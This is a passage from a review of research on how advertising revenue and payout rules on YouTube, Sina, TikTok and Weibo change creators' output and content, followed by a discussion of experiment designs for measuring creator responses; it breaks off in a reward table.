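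Each extra minute in the earlier length of a channel's videos raised its chance of moving into longer videos by about 2.9 percentage points and lowered the chance that a video was mainstream by about 0.6 points. (Kerkhof counted a channel as having moved if the share of its videos lasting ten to fourteen minutes rose by at least five points.) As in the calculation for the payment programme with random invitations, dividing 0.6 by 2.9 gives the effect among channels that moved because their videos were already close to ten minutes, a fall of about 21 points. *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube* (Kerkhof, 2024), a German summary, gives the fall as 22.6 points, with a standard error of 4.8, from a starting level of 44.8%. The published article, *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024), reports a fall of about 20 points.

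Without the instrument, the comparison gives a difference of 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that earlier video length affected later subjects only through the new option. Kerkhof's month-by-month estimates support this assumption, since they fluctuate around zero before November 2015 and then turn negative and keep falling.

I see a harder problem in what the new option required.

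 To get more breaks, creators had to make longer videos, and someone with ten minutes to fill may choose different subjects even if no viewer minds the ads. The instrument can't separate the effect of the ads from the effect of the length. The number of ads also changed less than one might expect. In a random subsample of 500 channels, the average number of breaks in videos of ten minutes or more rose only from 0.86 to 1.04, and the share with more than one break rose from 17.7% to 20.7%. (Creators can add breaks to old videos later, which would hide part of the increase.)

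Keywords are also a crude guide to a video's subject. The top mainstream keywords in Kerkhof's German summary include names such as "minecraft" and "bmw", but also the German words for "German", "instructions" and "test". The same video could therefore count as mainstream or not depending on which keywords its creator chose. The number of keywords per video hardly changed, and Kerkhof found similar results with other definitions of mainstream content, but neither check rules out relabelling.

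Even if the result is taken at face value, the mainstream share fell mostly because creators added other material. Those who gained the option uploaded about two more videos a month and only about 0.15 fewer mainstream ones, so viewers with popular tastes lost little. The change came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers. Smaller channels, for which an extra ad break earned almost nothing, kept to their old subjects.

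It is less clear whether the videos got better. Views rose by about 20% in the plain comparison and by more than twice that with the instrument, but the larger estimate shrinks by a third and becomes statistically weak once each channel is allowed its own trend. Likes fell by about four percentage points as a share of all likes and dislikes, from 91%. Worse videos would explain that fall, but so would good videos with annoying ad breaks. The rise in views is also ambiguous, because YouTube takes a cut of advertising income and, as Kerkhof notes, its recommender may therefore have favoured videos with more breaks.

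### Revenue sharing on a Chinese blog platform

Bloggers on the Chinese portal Sina moved the other way when they began to earn from ads. Sina kept its plan to share ad revenue with bloggers secret from its rivals until it announced the plan on 11 September 2007. After a trial with invited bloggers, it opened the programme in April 2008 to anyone whose blog had drawn at least 700 page views a week for four weeks. Members received half the revenue, initially about $0.69 per thousand ad impressions.

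Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, compared 4,200 bloggers who joined after April 2008 with 26,974 who didn't, using about 4.4 million posts. They called a post popular if it carried one of the month's 150 most viewed tags. These posts were 23% of the total but drew 63% of page views.

| Average share of popular posts | Before the announcement | During the trial | After the programme opened |
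|---|---|---|---|
| Bloggers who eventually joined | 27.9% | 33.1% | 41.2% |
| Bloggers who never joined | 12.1% | 12.4% | 12.5% |

The groups differed long before anyone earned money, which is the main difficulty with the study. Bloggers who already liked popular subjects could reach 700 views more easily, and they may also have been the most inclined to move further toward those subjects. Comparing each blogger with their own past removes fixed differences in taste, but not differences in how tastes were changing.

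To deal with this, Sun and Zhu used two instruments: the time since a blogger's first post and the blogger's past posting rate. Bloggers who started earlier or posted more often could more easily reach 700 views a week. These instruments are more doubtful than Kerkhof's, because someone who has posted daily for two years may follow the news differently from a beginner, whether or not they are paid. Several other methods, including matching members to similar non-members, also gave a significant effect.

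The popular share rose by seven to eight points relative to non-members when measured from the date each blogger joined, and by 13 points with the instruments when measured from the announcement. The larger figure makes sense if bloggers changed subjects early to qualify, and the table shows the share rising during the trial, before most of them could join. About half of the increase came from three subjects: the stock market, celebrities and sexually suggestive material.

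Moderately popular bloggers changed the most. The most popular bloggers already wrote about popular subjects, so they had less to change. The effect lasted, and on some measures it grew.

Sun and Zhu also report that quality rose. They measured it by how often readers bookmarked a post, its length, and its number of pictures and video clips. Members' posts went from an average of 0.4 pictures before the announcement to 2.4 after the programme opened, while non-members' posts fell from 0.9 to 0.7. The evidence from length is weaker, because the gap between the groups widened by about 200 characters but members' posts grew by only 85, and the rest came from non-members writing less. Pictures and characters show effort more than value, since a blogger can add both to a poor post. Bookmarks are better evidence because they come from readers, though a stock tip may attract more of them than an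 equally good essay.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Kerkhof attributes the disagreement to the type of advertising. An ad break in a video interrupts the viewer, so it can discourage viewing. Sina's ads appeared in a small window in the corner of the screen and vanished within two or three seconds, so they barely bothered readers.

An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter. A creator can make a video on a popular subject, where many rivals offer something similar, or on a niche subject, where few do. Each ad break earns $4 per thousand views.

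| | Popular subject | Niche subject |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers with one break | 1,000 | 600 |
| Viewers with three breaks | 300 | 450 |
| Income with one break | $4.00 | $2.40 |
| Income with three breaks | $3.60 | $5.40 |

A creator limited to one ad break earns the most from the popular subject. Without the limit, the most profitable choice is a niche video with three breaks, because viewers with no alternative tolerate more advertising. Sina's bloggers, by contrast, couldn't add ads, and the existing ads didn't drive readers away, so income depended only on the number of readers.

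Two of Kerkhof's other results fit this account. Channels that gained the option became about 20 percentage points less likely to use the keywords that most other creators were using. They also had fewer distinct commenters relative to the number of comments, which suggests a more loyal audience. But a channel that moved into a niche for any other reason would probably show the same changes, so they don't show that the price of ads caused the move.

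The two settings also differ in ways unrelated to how annoying the ads were. Sina's bloggers went from earning nothing to earning per view, while the YouTube creators already earned from one ad break and so had a reason to seek a large audience. Sina admitted only blogs with enough traffic, which directly rewarded popular subjects. Only the YouTube creators had to change their format, by making longer videos.

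A proper test would randomly assign some creators interrupting ad breaks and others silent banners, with the same income per view. If Kerkhof is right, the first group should move towards niche content and the second towards the mainstream. Neither study makes a comparison like this. *Advertising and Content Creation on Digital Content Platforms* (Ren, 2024) does treat the amount of advertising and viewers' distaste for it as separate influences, but only in a theoretical model. Kerkhof's explanation is plausible, but the two cases behind it differ in too many respects to confirm it.

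### TikTok's one-minute requirement

Like YouTube's rule, TikTok's Creativity Program set a length threshold, but it paid nothing for videos of one minute or less. TikTok announced the programme in February 2023 and began it in the United States on 3 May.

*Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok* (Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales, 2025) compares two random samples of about 10,000 American videos each, one from a month before the start and one from a month after. Videos over a minute rose from 39 to 103, or from 0.39% to 1.03%. (A caption in the paper gives the earlier count as 42, which makes little difference.) The counts are small, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A standard calculation puts it between about 1.8-fold and 3.8-fold, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

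Other causes are harder to exclude, because the study has no comparison group, and Corso and colleagues describe their result as a correlation. Long videos were already spreading, and by their estimates the number posted in the United States grew about a hundredfold over three years, an average of roughly 14% a month. Two months of such growth would add about 30%, far less than the 164% increase in the samples, so the trend would have had to speed up sharply in those two months to explain the result. The ten weeks' notice could also have hidden part of the response, because creators who began making longer videos in March or April would have raised the "before" figure.

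Although the increase was proportionally large, it was tiny in absolute terms. About 99% of videos still ran for a minute or less, and the median length rose only from 13.4 to 14.7 seconds. Most people who post on TikTok have no realistic prospect of being paid, so an average over all uploads is a poor measure of how strongly professional creators responded.

Corso and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the money encouraged conspiracy theories. In a separate collection of 1.5 million videos at least a minute long, posted between 2021 and 2023, they identified conspiracy videos by hashtags linked to subjects such as the Illuminati. The share of conspiracy videos peaked at about 0.2% in 2021, then settled near 0.1% and stayed there after the programme began. Conspiracy videos got longer, but so did other videos.

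The stable share is mildly reassuring, since it gives no sign that the programme attracted conspiracy theorists more than anyone else. But a stable share of a growing total still means more long conspiracy videos. The hashtag method also misses creators who avoid obvious labels, which people hoping to be paid have a reason to do.

### Paying for corrections on Weibo

The Chinese social network Weibo lets users attach corrective notes to other people's posts. Weibo's staff review the notes and decide which to display. From 7 May 2025, Weibo paid 5 to 50 yuan for an approved note, and sometimes added the advertising income from the misleading post. Unlike the other schemes, this one paid only after someone had checked the work. Only the first approved note on a post earned anything, and an account could earn money from at most three notes a day.

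Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, had no unpaid comparison group. They fitted a statistical model to data from the 90 days before the change, projected it forward 90 days, and compared the projection with what actually happened.

| Daily average | Before | After | Projected without pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 |
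| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 |
| Notes on display | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Engagement per note (log scale) | 1.73 | 1.28 | 2.73 |

Output was about 140% above the projection, with a 90% interval from 85% to 220%. More people took part, and each active contributor wrote about 2.0 notes a day, up from 1.4. Lin and colleagues also ran the analysis on 19 earlier dates when nothing had changed, and none produced as large a jump. The number of contributors rose sharply at first and then declined, so some of the newcomers seem to have lost interest.

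Weibo said at the time that it received about 200 notes a day, but the study found only 17 because it relied on public posts with the right hashtag or similar markers. If payment also made contributors more likely to publicize their notes with such posts, the true increase in output was smaller than the study measured.

The finding that quality didn't change is also uncertain. The average score rose by a quarter of a point, exactly as the earlier trend predicted, but the interval around that prediction extends 0.24 points either way. The data therefore can't exclude a harmful effect nearly as large as the rise. The scores come from a language model that rated each note's relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. Its overall scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, but its scores for relevance and objectivity agreed poorly.

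The score also can't show whether contributors switched to easier targets, as one would expect from the multitask argument. A well-written correction of an obvious hoax may score as highly as one that took a day of research. One contributor estimated that a note took three to five times as long as an ordinary post, and conflicting sources made the work harder. Weibo based its payments on how misleading and widespread the post was and how timely and useful the note was, not on how long the checking took. Contributors said in interviews that rewards could influence which posts they chose, and some users complained about copied or low-effort notes.

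Engagement per note clearly fell, though the size of the fall depends on the projection. Converted back from the log scale, the total of likes, comments and reposts on a typical note fell from about 4.6 to 2.6. The model projected about 14 because engagement had been rising before May, but it is doubtful that such a rise would have continued for another three months. Part of the fall may simply be due to more notes competing for limited space and attention, since paying for notes did not increase the number that Weibo could review or that readers would look at. Only about 7% of notes written after the change were on display when the researchers collected their data, compared with 14% of those written before it.

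### What changed in every case and what did not

| | Amount produced | Form | Subject | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | About two more videos a month | Bunching just past ten minutes | Less mainstream | Lower share of likes |
| Sina | More posts | Longer posts, more pictures | More popular | More bookmarks |
| TikTok | Not measured | More videos over a minute | Conspiracy share stable | Not measured |
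| Weibo | About 140% above projection | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change |

Output rose in all three studies that measured it, and creators met the length requirement on both platforms that set one. Creators control output and length most directly. Anyone can upload another video or let one run past ten minutes, and the creator knows at once whether it qualifies. The agreement between the studies is more persuasive than any one of them, because their weaknesses differ. Self-selection could distort the Sina result, and a badly projected trend could distort the Weibo result, but neither problem explains why YouTube videos began to cluster just past ten minutes.

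The most profitable subject depends on what rivals offer and how much advertising viewers will tolerate, so the same promise of ad income could plausibly push creators towards the mainstream on one platform and away from it on another. Quality may depend on whether poor work still earns money. Weibo's review gave contributors a reason not to submit poor work, while a YouTube creator could earn money from a padded video as long as people watched it. The quality measures also differ so much that a rise in bookmarks and a fall in the share of likes may not conflict. A designer could have predicted from the payout formula alone that videos would get longer, but not whether viewers would welcome the change.

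## Studies of creators who lost advertising income

If the chance to earn from ads leads creators to post more, losing that chance should lead them to post less. Losses are easier to study in one respect, because few creators choose to lose ad income, whereas Sina's bloggers chose whether to join. YouTube cut the income of many creators at once in 2018 and again in 2020.

### The 2018 entry threshold

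In 2017 large advertisers left YouTube after finding their ads beside hate speech and extremist videos, a boycott that became known as the "Adpocalypse". YouTube responded by shrinking its partner programme, which shares ad revenue with creators, so that its staff could check more of the members by hand. In January 2018 it announced that from February channels would need 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous twelve months, instead of 10,000 lifetime views. It removed existing members who fell short, most of whom had done nothing wrong, but let them reapply once they qualified.

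Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023), in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, compare German channels on either side of the subscriber threshold. Their list from December 2017, before the announcement, shows which channels belonged to the programme, and they collected data on the same channels again in late 2020. Their main sample contains 484 channels with 900 to 1,200 subscribers.

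Abou El-Komboz and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design. They fit one line to the channels below 1,000 subscribers and another to those above, weighting channels near the threshold more heavily, and measure the gap between the lines at 1,000. They exclude channels within ten subscribers of the threshold, in case some had pushed themselves over it, and find no sign of bunching there.

Over the next six months, channels that lost access uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than those that kept it, compared with a sample average of 3.2. Their share of likes among all likes and dislikes was 4.8 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 91%. They also used 25 fewer different keywords a month, compared with an average of 42. The study treats using fewer keywords as covering a narrower range of subjects.

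The fall in uploads is large, and its direction is a little surprising, because in theory a threshold motivates people most when they are close to it. A creator with 950 subscribers had good reason to work harder. The average channel in the sample had gained about 29 subscribers a month since its first video, and at that rate it would have gained another 50 in less than two months. If the estimate is right, discouragement outweighed the incentive to reach the threshold.

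But the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the fall in uploads runs from 0.1 to 5.5 videos a month, and the results depend on how far from the threshold the comparison extends.

| Subscribers | Channels | Uploads per month | Share of likes | Keywords per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,100 | 263 | −3.1 | −3.9 points | −30 |
| 900 to 1,200 | 428 | −2.8 | −4.8 points | −25 |
| 800 to 1,400 | 827 | −1.2 | −1.0 points | −12 |

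None of the estimates in the top row is statistically significant. In the bottom row, only the keywords estimate is significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. Replacing the straight lines with curves makes all three results insignificant. Still, every version points in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

The results for likes and keywords are weaker evidence than they seem. Channels below the threshold already had a like share 3.5 points lower than channels above it in the six months before the rule changed, so only about 1.3 points of the gap are new. A channel that posts fewer videos will also use fewer keywords in a month, even if its subjects stay the same. At the sample's average of about 13 keywords per video, posting 2.8 fewer videos could remove as many as 36 keywords, more than the fall the study found.

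Watch time causes a different problem because YouTube doesn't publish it. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues estimated it by assuming that viewers watch half of each video. They adjusted for this estimate but divided the channels by subscriber count alone. A channel with 1,100 subscribers and 2,000 hours is therefore counted as having kept its income, although it lost it. There may be many such channels. The paper reports that 80% of the sample is below the threshold, which is almost impossible for a group that averages 1,026 subscribers and has none above 1,200. The figure makes more sense if it includes channels that fell short on hours. Having them in the comparison group would normally make the measured effect too small, so they probably don't explain the result, but they make it harder to interpret.

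About 46% of the original channels had disappeared by late 2020, and the main analysis excludes them. If the rule drove them out, its true effect was larger than the estimate. But the missing channels had averaged 1,097 subscribers, against 1,027 for the survivors, which suggests that most had been above the threshold. They had also uploaded less often. If inactive channels disappeared mainly from above the threshold, the survivors there would look more productive than those below it even if the rule had no effect. A standard correction for exit left the estimates unchanged, though it may not detect much in a sample this small.

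The upload analysis also seems to leave out channels that still existed but uploaded nothing. It includes 359 channels over three months, 428 over six and 465 over twelve, an increase we would expect if the study dropped channels with no uploads in the period instead of counting their uploads as zero.

### The end of personalization for children's videos

The second case involves far more channels and much more money. The US Federal Trade Commission accused YouTube of collecting personal data from children without their parents' consent. In September 2019 YouTube's parent company agreed to pay $170 million, and YouTube agreed to stop. From 1 January 2020 it no longer showed personalized ads on videos made for children. Advertisers could still choose a subject or a channel, but they couldn't target particular viewers, and they pay less for ads without that targeting. YouTube keeps its ad prices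 private, but one children's creator gave researchers data that showed a 73% fall in price.

Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, follow 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. The title refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Before the settlement, 697 of the channels made only children's videos, 597 made some, and 3,772 made none. The last group is the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis. Some channels began to cut back as soon as they heard about the settlement, so the study treats September to December 2019 as a separate period, not as part of the "before" period.

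Children's channels released 18% fewer videos after the change, and their views fell by 20%. An early version of the study, summarized in the Program on Economics & Privacy's *New Publication* (2023), reported falls of 13% in videos released and 22% in views.

Quality seems to have fallen too. Johnson and colleagues compared each video's transcript with the channel's earlier ones and counted a video as original if at least half of it was new. In their 2024 draft, the share of original videos fell by 11% and the share with manually written captions fell by 27%. The version of *COPPAcalypse?* later published in *Management Science* reports falls of 9% and 28%. It also reports a 9% fall in viewers' ratings, which the draft measured by likes per view.

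Reusing old songs in a compilation lets a channel keep up a regular schedule at little expense, and it isn't necessarily worse for the audience. YouTube had also stopped letting people add children's videos to playlists, which gave parents who wanted half an hour of songs a new reason to choose a compilation. The fall in captions is harder to see as harmless. Accurate captions cost money, but they help children who are deaf or learning to read.

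The captions also complicate the multitask argument, which predicts that paying less for a measured task should free effort for unmeasured ones. Captions probably bring in few extra views, so by that argument creators should have added more of them, or at least no fewer, once views paid less. Instead, captions fell by more than output did, probably because ad income had been paying for them. A designer who cuts the reward for a flawed measure may therefore lose good work that the reward had been funding, as well as the gaming it encouraged.

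Among the mixed channels, 36% switched entirely to other content, compared with 2.3% of the channels that had made only children's videos. Some of this switching may be relabelling, since the law covers children under 13 and a channel can aim at 13-year-olds without changing much. Creators who specialized in children's videos had fewer options, and 17.5% of their channels released nothing in 2020, compared with 5.1% of the comparison group.

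It is unclear whether creators were responding to the loss of money or of reach. YouTube removed subscriber notifications and other features along with personalized ads, and according to the 2024 draft it also rebuilt search and recommendations for children's videos without personal data. Johnson and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. If ad prices fell by 73% for everyone, a 20% fall in views would bring the total loss of ad income to about 78%, so the lower prices would account for most of the loss. But reach also matters to creators for other reasons, including sponsorship.

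Large channels appear to have posted less without losing viewers, which suggests that ad prices are the more likely cause of the cuts. Among channels that made only children's videos, the largest quarter cut uploads by 11% with no detectable loss of views, while the smallest quarter cut uploads by 24% and lost 36% of their views. The largest mixed channels cut uploads by 9.5%, and their views, if anything, rose. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the fall in uploads for the largest children's channels is only marginally significant and output on mixed channels was already drifting down before the settlement.

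Creators' output fell much less than ad prices apparently did. Large children's channels also sell toys and sponsorships, and some earn from the YouTube Kids app, which had never carried personalized ads. A payout formula has less influence over creators with other income.

The pandemic began ten weeks after the change, which makes any comparison of 2019 with 2020 less reliable. Johnson and colleagues also chose their channels from a list of those still popular in June 2021, so the worst-hit may be missing, which would understate the effect. Advertisers may also have moved their money to the comparison channels, encouraging those channels to post more, which would exaggerate the effect. To check this, the researchers dropped the comparison channels, compared children's channels with their own record a year earlier, and found almost the same fall in uploads.

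Kircher and Foerderer studied the same settlement in a 2023 preprint, using 1,676 educational channels from several English-speaking countries. According to Johnson and colleagues' account of the preprint, uploads fell by 9.6% and the share of videos made for children fell by 12.8 percentage points. Both studies found that output fell, but by different amounts. They contradict each other on new subscriptions, which rose for the least popular children's channels in Kircher and Foerderer's sample but fell most for the smallest children's channels in the larger study.

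Johnson and colleagues suggest the reason may be that Kircher and Foerderer left out channels that quit, which could also explain part of the gap in uploads. The share of channels that stopped posting in 2020 was about 12 percentage points higher among children's channels than among comparison channels. If those additional channels had been posting at the average rate, their exit would account for roughly two-thirds of the 18% fall. They probably posted less than average, so their exit likely accounts for less than that. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the gap, because educational channels in the larger study cut their output nearly as much as the others.

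These findings don't show that children were worse off. Fairplay, which campaigned for the case against YouTube, argues in *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* that the way people make and think about children's media needs to change, and a smaller supply of videos might be part of that. Johnson and colleagues accept that their results would overstate the harm if YouTube is addictive or otherwise bad for children. Whether children were worse off also depends on what they did with the time instead, which the study doesn't measure.

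### Creators who turned to Patreon

A creator who posts less on YouTube may be working just as hard somewhere else. On Patreon, fans pay a creator a monthly subscription, usually in return for extra material. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube "Adpocalypse"*, use a simple model to predict what happens when YouTube pays less. In an example with invented numbers, a creator has ten hours a week, and each hour on YouTube earns $50. The first hour on Patreon earns $80, and each further hour earns $10 less than the one before, because the creator makes the most profitable extras first. The creator can earn the most by spending three hours on Patreon and seven on YouTube, since a fourth hour on Patreon would earn the same $50 as YouTube. If YouTube's rate falls to $30, the best choice is five hours on each.

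To test this, Andres and colleagues compared video creators on Patreon who were also on YouTube with those who were not, from August 2017 to August 2018. The data cover more than 2.8 million posts, according to *Threat of Falling Revenues Drives YouTubers towards Patreon*, a summary by ZEW, the German research institute that took part. After YouTube tightened its rules in January 2018, creators with a YouTube channel published more subscriber-only posts than the comparison group and gained more paying members and likes.

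Andres and colleagues take the extra likes as a sign of better quality, but more members would produce more likes even if quality stayed the same. Sympathy could also explain the rise in membership, since fans may have subscribed after hearing that a favourite creator had lost ad income. In that case, audiences changed their behaviour first, and creators might then have posted more because they had more subscribers to serve.

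The study also used software to rate the language in post titles and found that subscriber-only posts became more toxic. YouTube's rules had made such material less profitable there, and some of it apparently moved elsewhere. A company that measured only its own site would have recorded an improvement and missed this increase.

The model assumes that creators always work the same total number of hours, so it can't show how many gave up. The Patreon data don't show this either. Creators who already had paying fans were probably better able to move than a hobbyist with 950 subscribers, so these results don't explain the missing uploads in the German study.

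### Money, attention and status

All of these studies assume that money matters to creators. But most people who post online earn little or nothing, so they may mainly want an audience or the status of being a recognized "YouTuber". If so, a payout formula would have only a minor influence, and researchers may be mistaking the effects of attention and status for effects of the formula.

The 2018 threshold looks like good evidence for this view. YouTube said 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year, and 90% had earned less than $2.50 in the previous month. Channels near the threshold may have earned more. At five minutes per view, the threshold of 4,000 hours comes to 48,000 views, which would earn $144 to $240 a year, or $12 to $20 a month, at the usual estimate of $3 to $5 per thousand views. Even that seems too little to motivate someone to make three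 more videos. Some of the affected creators said they minded losing YouTube's endorsement more than the income. But someone who earns $15 a month may be working for what they hope to earn in a few years, and the new rule made that income look further off.

Abou El-Komboz and colleagues tried to separate the motives by comparing types of creator. They expected a stronger reaction from niche creators, who presumably work for love of the subject and would take removal as a sign that YouTube didn't value it. Mainstream creators could hope to requalify and recover most of what they had lost. They also expected a stronger reaction from experienced creators, who had invested more of their identity in the platform. The table gives the estimated effect of losing access on each group, with standard errors in brackets.

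| | Uploads per month | Share of likes (points) | Keywords per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | −1.3 (1.4) | −3.4 (4.2) | −33 (21) |
| Mainstream | −3.6 (2.1) | −6.1 (3.0) | −20 (10) |
| More experienced | −3.8 (2.0) | −4.8 (3.5) | −34 (16) |
| Less experienced | −0.8 (1.6) | −4.5 (2.6) | −8 (13) |

The prediction about niche creators was mostly wrong. Their uploads and likes fell less than those of mainstream creators, and only their keywords fell more. The prediction about experience was more accurate. Experienced creators cut uploads and keywords much more than newer ones, though likes fell about the same amount for both groups.

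The study concludes that the loss of money alone can't explain this pattern, but the groups are too small to establish that the pattern exists. Experienced creators cut about 3.0 more uploads a month than newer ones, with a standard error of about 2.6, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Chance could just as easily explain any other contrast in the table. When the study measures experience by the number of earlier uploads, the difference is 4.6 with a standard error of about 2.5, which is more suggestive. But creators who had posted the most also had the most uploads to cut, whatever their reasons for posting.

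The labels are also rough. The study calls a channel "niche" if even one of its videos in the period lacked a mainstream keyword, so a channel that was 95% mainstream could count as niche. And the theory fits too many possible results. A strong reaction from niche creators would have shown that they felt rejected. When the reaction was weak, Abou El-Komboz and colleagues took it as a sign that these creators enjoy the work for its own sake. Both readings are reasonable, but since either reaction would have supported intrinsic motives, the result is a weak test of them.

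The other two cases fit the objection less well. Children's creators on YouTube cut their output even though YouTube didn't expel them from the partner programme or tell them that their work was unwelcome. Lost attention could explain the cuts by small channels, but not by the largest ones, whose views held up. Attention explains the Patreon case even less well, because Patreon does little to help new viewers find a creator, and creators who put more work into subscriber-only posts were choosing a smaller audience that paid. Devoted fans do offer a kind of recognition, so status may still have played a part.

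Money therefore seems to matter to creators who earn a meaningful amount, but there is too little evidence on those who earn almost nothing to tell whether they miss the income or the title of partner. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suggest that an experiment could separate the two. For instance, the next time YouTube raises its requirements, it could let some of the removed creators keep the title without the income and others keep the income without the title.

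## Randomized experiments, and why ordinary platform tests miss the creators' response

Platforms run randomized experiments all the time, but mostly on viewers. In an ordinary A/B test of a new ranking objective, a platform picks perhaps 1% of viewers at random, ranks their feeds by the new objective and compares them with everyone else. Randomization removes the self-selection problem in the Sina study. But both groups see content from the same creators, so the test can't show what creators will do once the new objective applies to everyone.

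### A gain in the test and a loss after launch

Suppose a platform has 100 videos. Twenty are long and detailed, and viewers rate them 4 out of 5. The other 80 are short, and viewers rate them 3. The current ranking ignores length, so each video gets 10,000 views and the average rating per view is 3.2. The platform then tests a new objective, watch time, which gives each long video four times as many views as each short one. In the test group, half of all views go to long videos, and the average rating rises to 3.5.

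Someone who makes short videos could pad them. During the test, 99% of viewers still have the old ranking, so a long video gets about 10,150 views and a short one about 9,960. Views vary so widely from one video to the next that no creator would notice a gap of less than 2%. At launch, a long video gets 25,000 views and a short one gets 6,250. Suppose half of the people who make short videos respond by padding them, viewers rate the padded videos 2, and the recommender treats them like any other long video.

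| | Old ranking | New ranking in the test | New ranking after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, detailed videos | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Short videos | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Padded videos | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Average rating per view | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The test correctly measured how the new objective performs on the old catalogue. Running it for longer wouldn't reveal how creators respond to the new objective, because they gain almost nothing from padding as long as 99% of viewers keep the old ranking.

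Keeping a few viewers on the old ranking after launch reveals only part of the harm. In the example, those viewers would give an average rating of 2.8, only 0.1 above everyone else, although the launch has lowered ratings by 0.5. The gap is small because they, too, choose from a catalogue that now contains padded videos.

A test can also underestimate an objective's benefits. An objective that rewards careful work may do nothing for viewers during the test, because little careful work exists yet, but improve the catalogue over the following year.

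Platform engineers know about the problem. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), which describes a platform with over 4 million uploads a day, explains that a test that splits only users can't measure effects on creators, because both groups of users share the same creators. Research has been slower to address the problem. In *The impact of recommender systems on content consumption and production*, Chan describes the effect of these systems on production as understudied.

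### Dividing the creators

A platform can instead apply the new rule to a random subset of creators. According to *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024), this is the natural choice for paid promotion because budgets and exposure limits apply to each creator.

Ranking objectives are harder to test this way. Each viewer's feed contains videos from both groups, so the platform has to rank one group by the new objective and the other by the old one, then merge the two lists. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) gives this as the reason such experiments are more intricate than tests on viewers. For example, a predicted watch time of 1.5 minutes and a 40% chance of a click have no common scale, so the result depends partly on how the platform merges the lists.

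Creators also compete for the same viewers, so treating one creator changes what happens to others, a problem called interference. Suppose every creator gets 1,000 views a month and makes one post for every 100 views. The platform boosts half of them to 1,500 views each, which leaves 500 for each of the others. The boosted creators now make 15 posts each and the others make 5, so the measured difference is ten posts. Only five of those are posts the boosted creators added, and the other five come from the comparison group posting less. If the platform boosted everyone, views and output would not change.

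Boosting only a tiny share of creators protects the comparison group, because few views shift from other creators to the boosted ones, but it doesn't make the result a good forecast of a full launch. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, point out that multiplying every creator's ranking score by the same number leaves the order unchanged, so nobody gets a boost.

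Another design randomizes clusters of users instead of individuals. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) used "ego clusters" to test a ranking that gave weight to the feedback a post's creator would receive. A simple version of the ranking raised the number of retained creators by 5.26%. A separate experiment tested viewers' reactions.

### Isolating a small market

Dividing both creators and viewers into separate markets solves more of the problem. The platform puts, say, 10% of each into a treatment market and another 10% of each into a control market, and shows these viewers only videos from their own market. The new objective then affects every view a creator in the treatment market gets. In the padding example, long videos would get four times as many views as short ones, as they would after a launch.

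*The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and LinkedIn have used versions of this design, and that LinkedIn's researchers found interference bias of up to 230% of the effect they were measuring. Shen and colleagues, who work at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured how much isolation itself reduces viewing time. They gave every group the same ranking, so any difference had to come from the design. With 10% of viewers in each group, cutting the share of creators available from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time on exploration content (new material from creators the viewer has no connection with) by 12.3%. In a smaller market, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the reduction was 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large or less.

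The loss arises because a recommender looks for the best match, and a smaller catalogue has a worse best match. If a viewer normally has *n* candidates and isolation keeps a fraction *p*, the proportional loss is

*L*(*p*) = 1 − E[best of *pn*]/E[best of *n*],

where E means the expected value. One might expect this loss to vanish on a huge platform, but it depends on how exceptional the best matches are. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, the loss is approximately ln(1/*p*)/(ln *n* + 0.577). Keeping a tenth of 10,000 candidates then costs about 24%, and keeping a tenth of a million costs 16%. If a few videos suit a viewer far better than all the others, the loss approaches 1 − *p*^(1/α), where a smaller α means more extreme best matches. The size of the platform has dropped out of this formula. With α = 10, keeping a tenth of the catalogue costs about 21% however many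 candidates there are.

Both markets have the same loss, so comparing them is still fair, but viewers with fewer good alternatives might tolerate padding they would skip on the full platform. Creators' incentives change too, because average engagement per creator falls by the same proportion *L*(*p*). Shen and colleagues leave creators' output to a companion study. The experiment also has to last long enough for creators to notice the new rewards and make different videos, which could take months.

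Randomizing whole countries avoids shrinking the catalogue, because viewers in each country keep their usual choice of local creators. Published examples are scarce. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) cites a conference paper on "country-diverted experiments", but none of the field experiments below randomized countries to study creators.

Randomizing by country gives a small sample. Suppose a platform assigns ten countries to a new objective and ten to the old one, and growth in uploads normally varies between countries with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so an effect smaller than about 9 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Creators with an international audience would also face both objectives at once.

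### What creators did with more pay and attention

A small payment can change how many people post. In August 2021, a large short-video platform offered some of its less active creators a reward for posting at least one video within a week. In *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analyse 7.3 million less active creators, randomly assigned to one of four reward levels or a control group.

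| Reward (US cents, approximate) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
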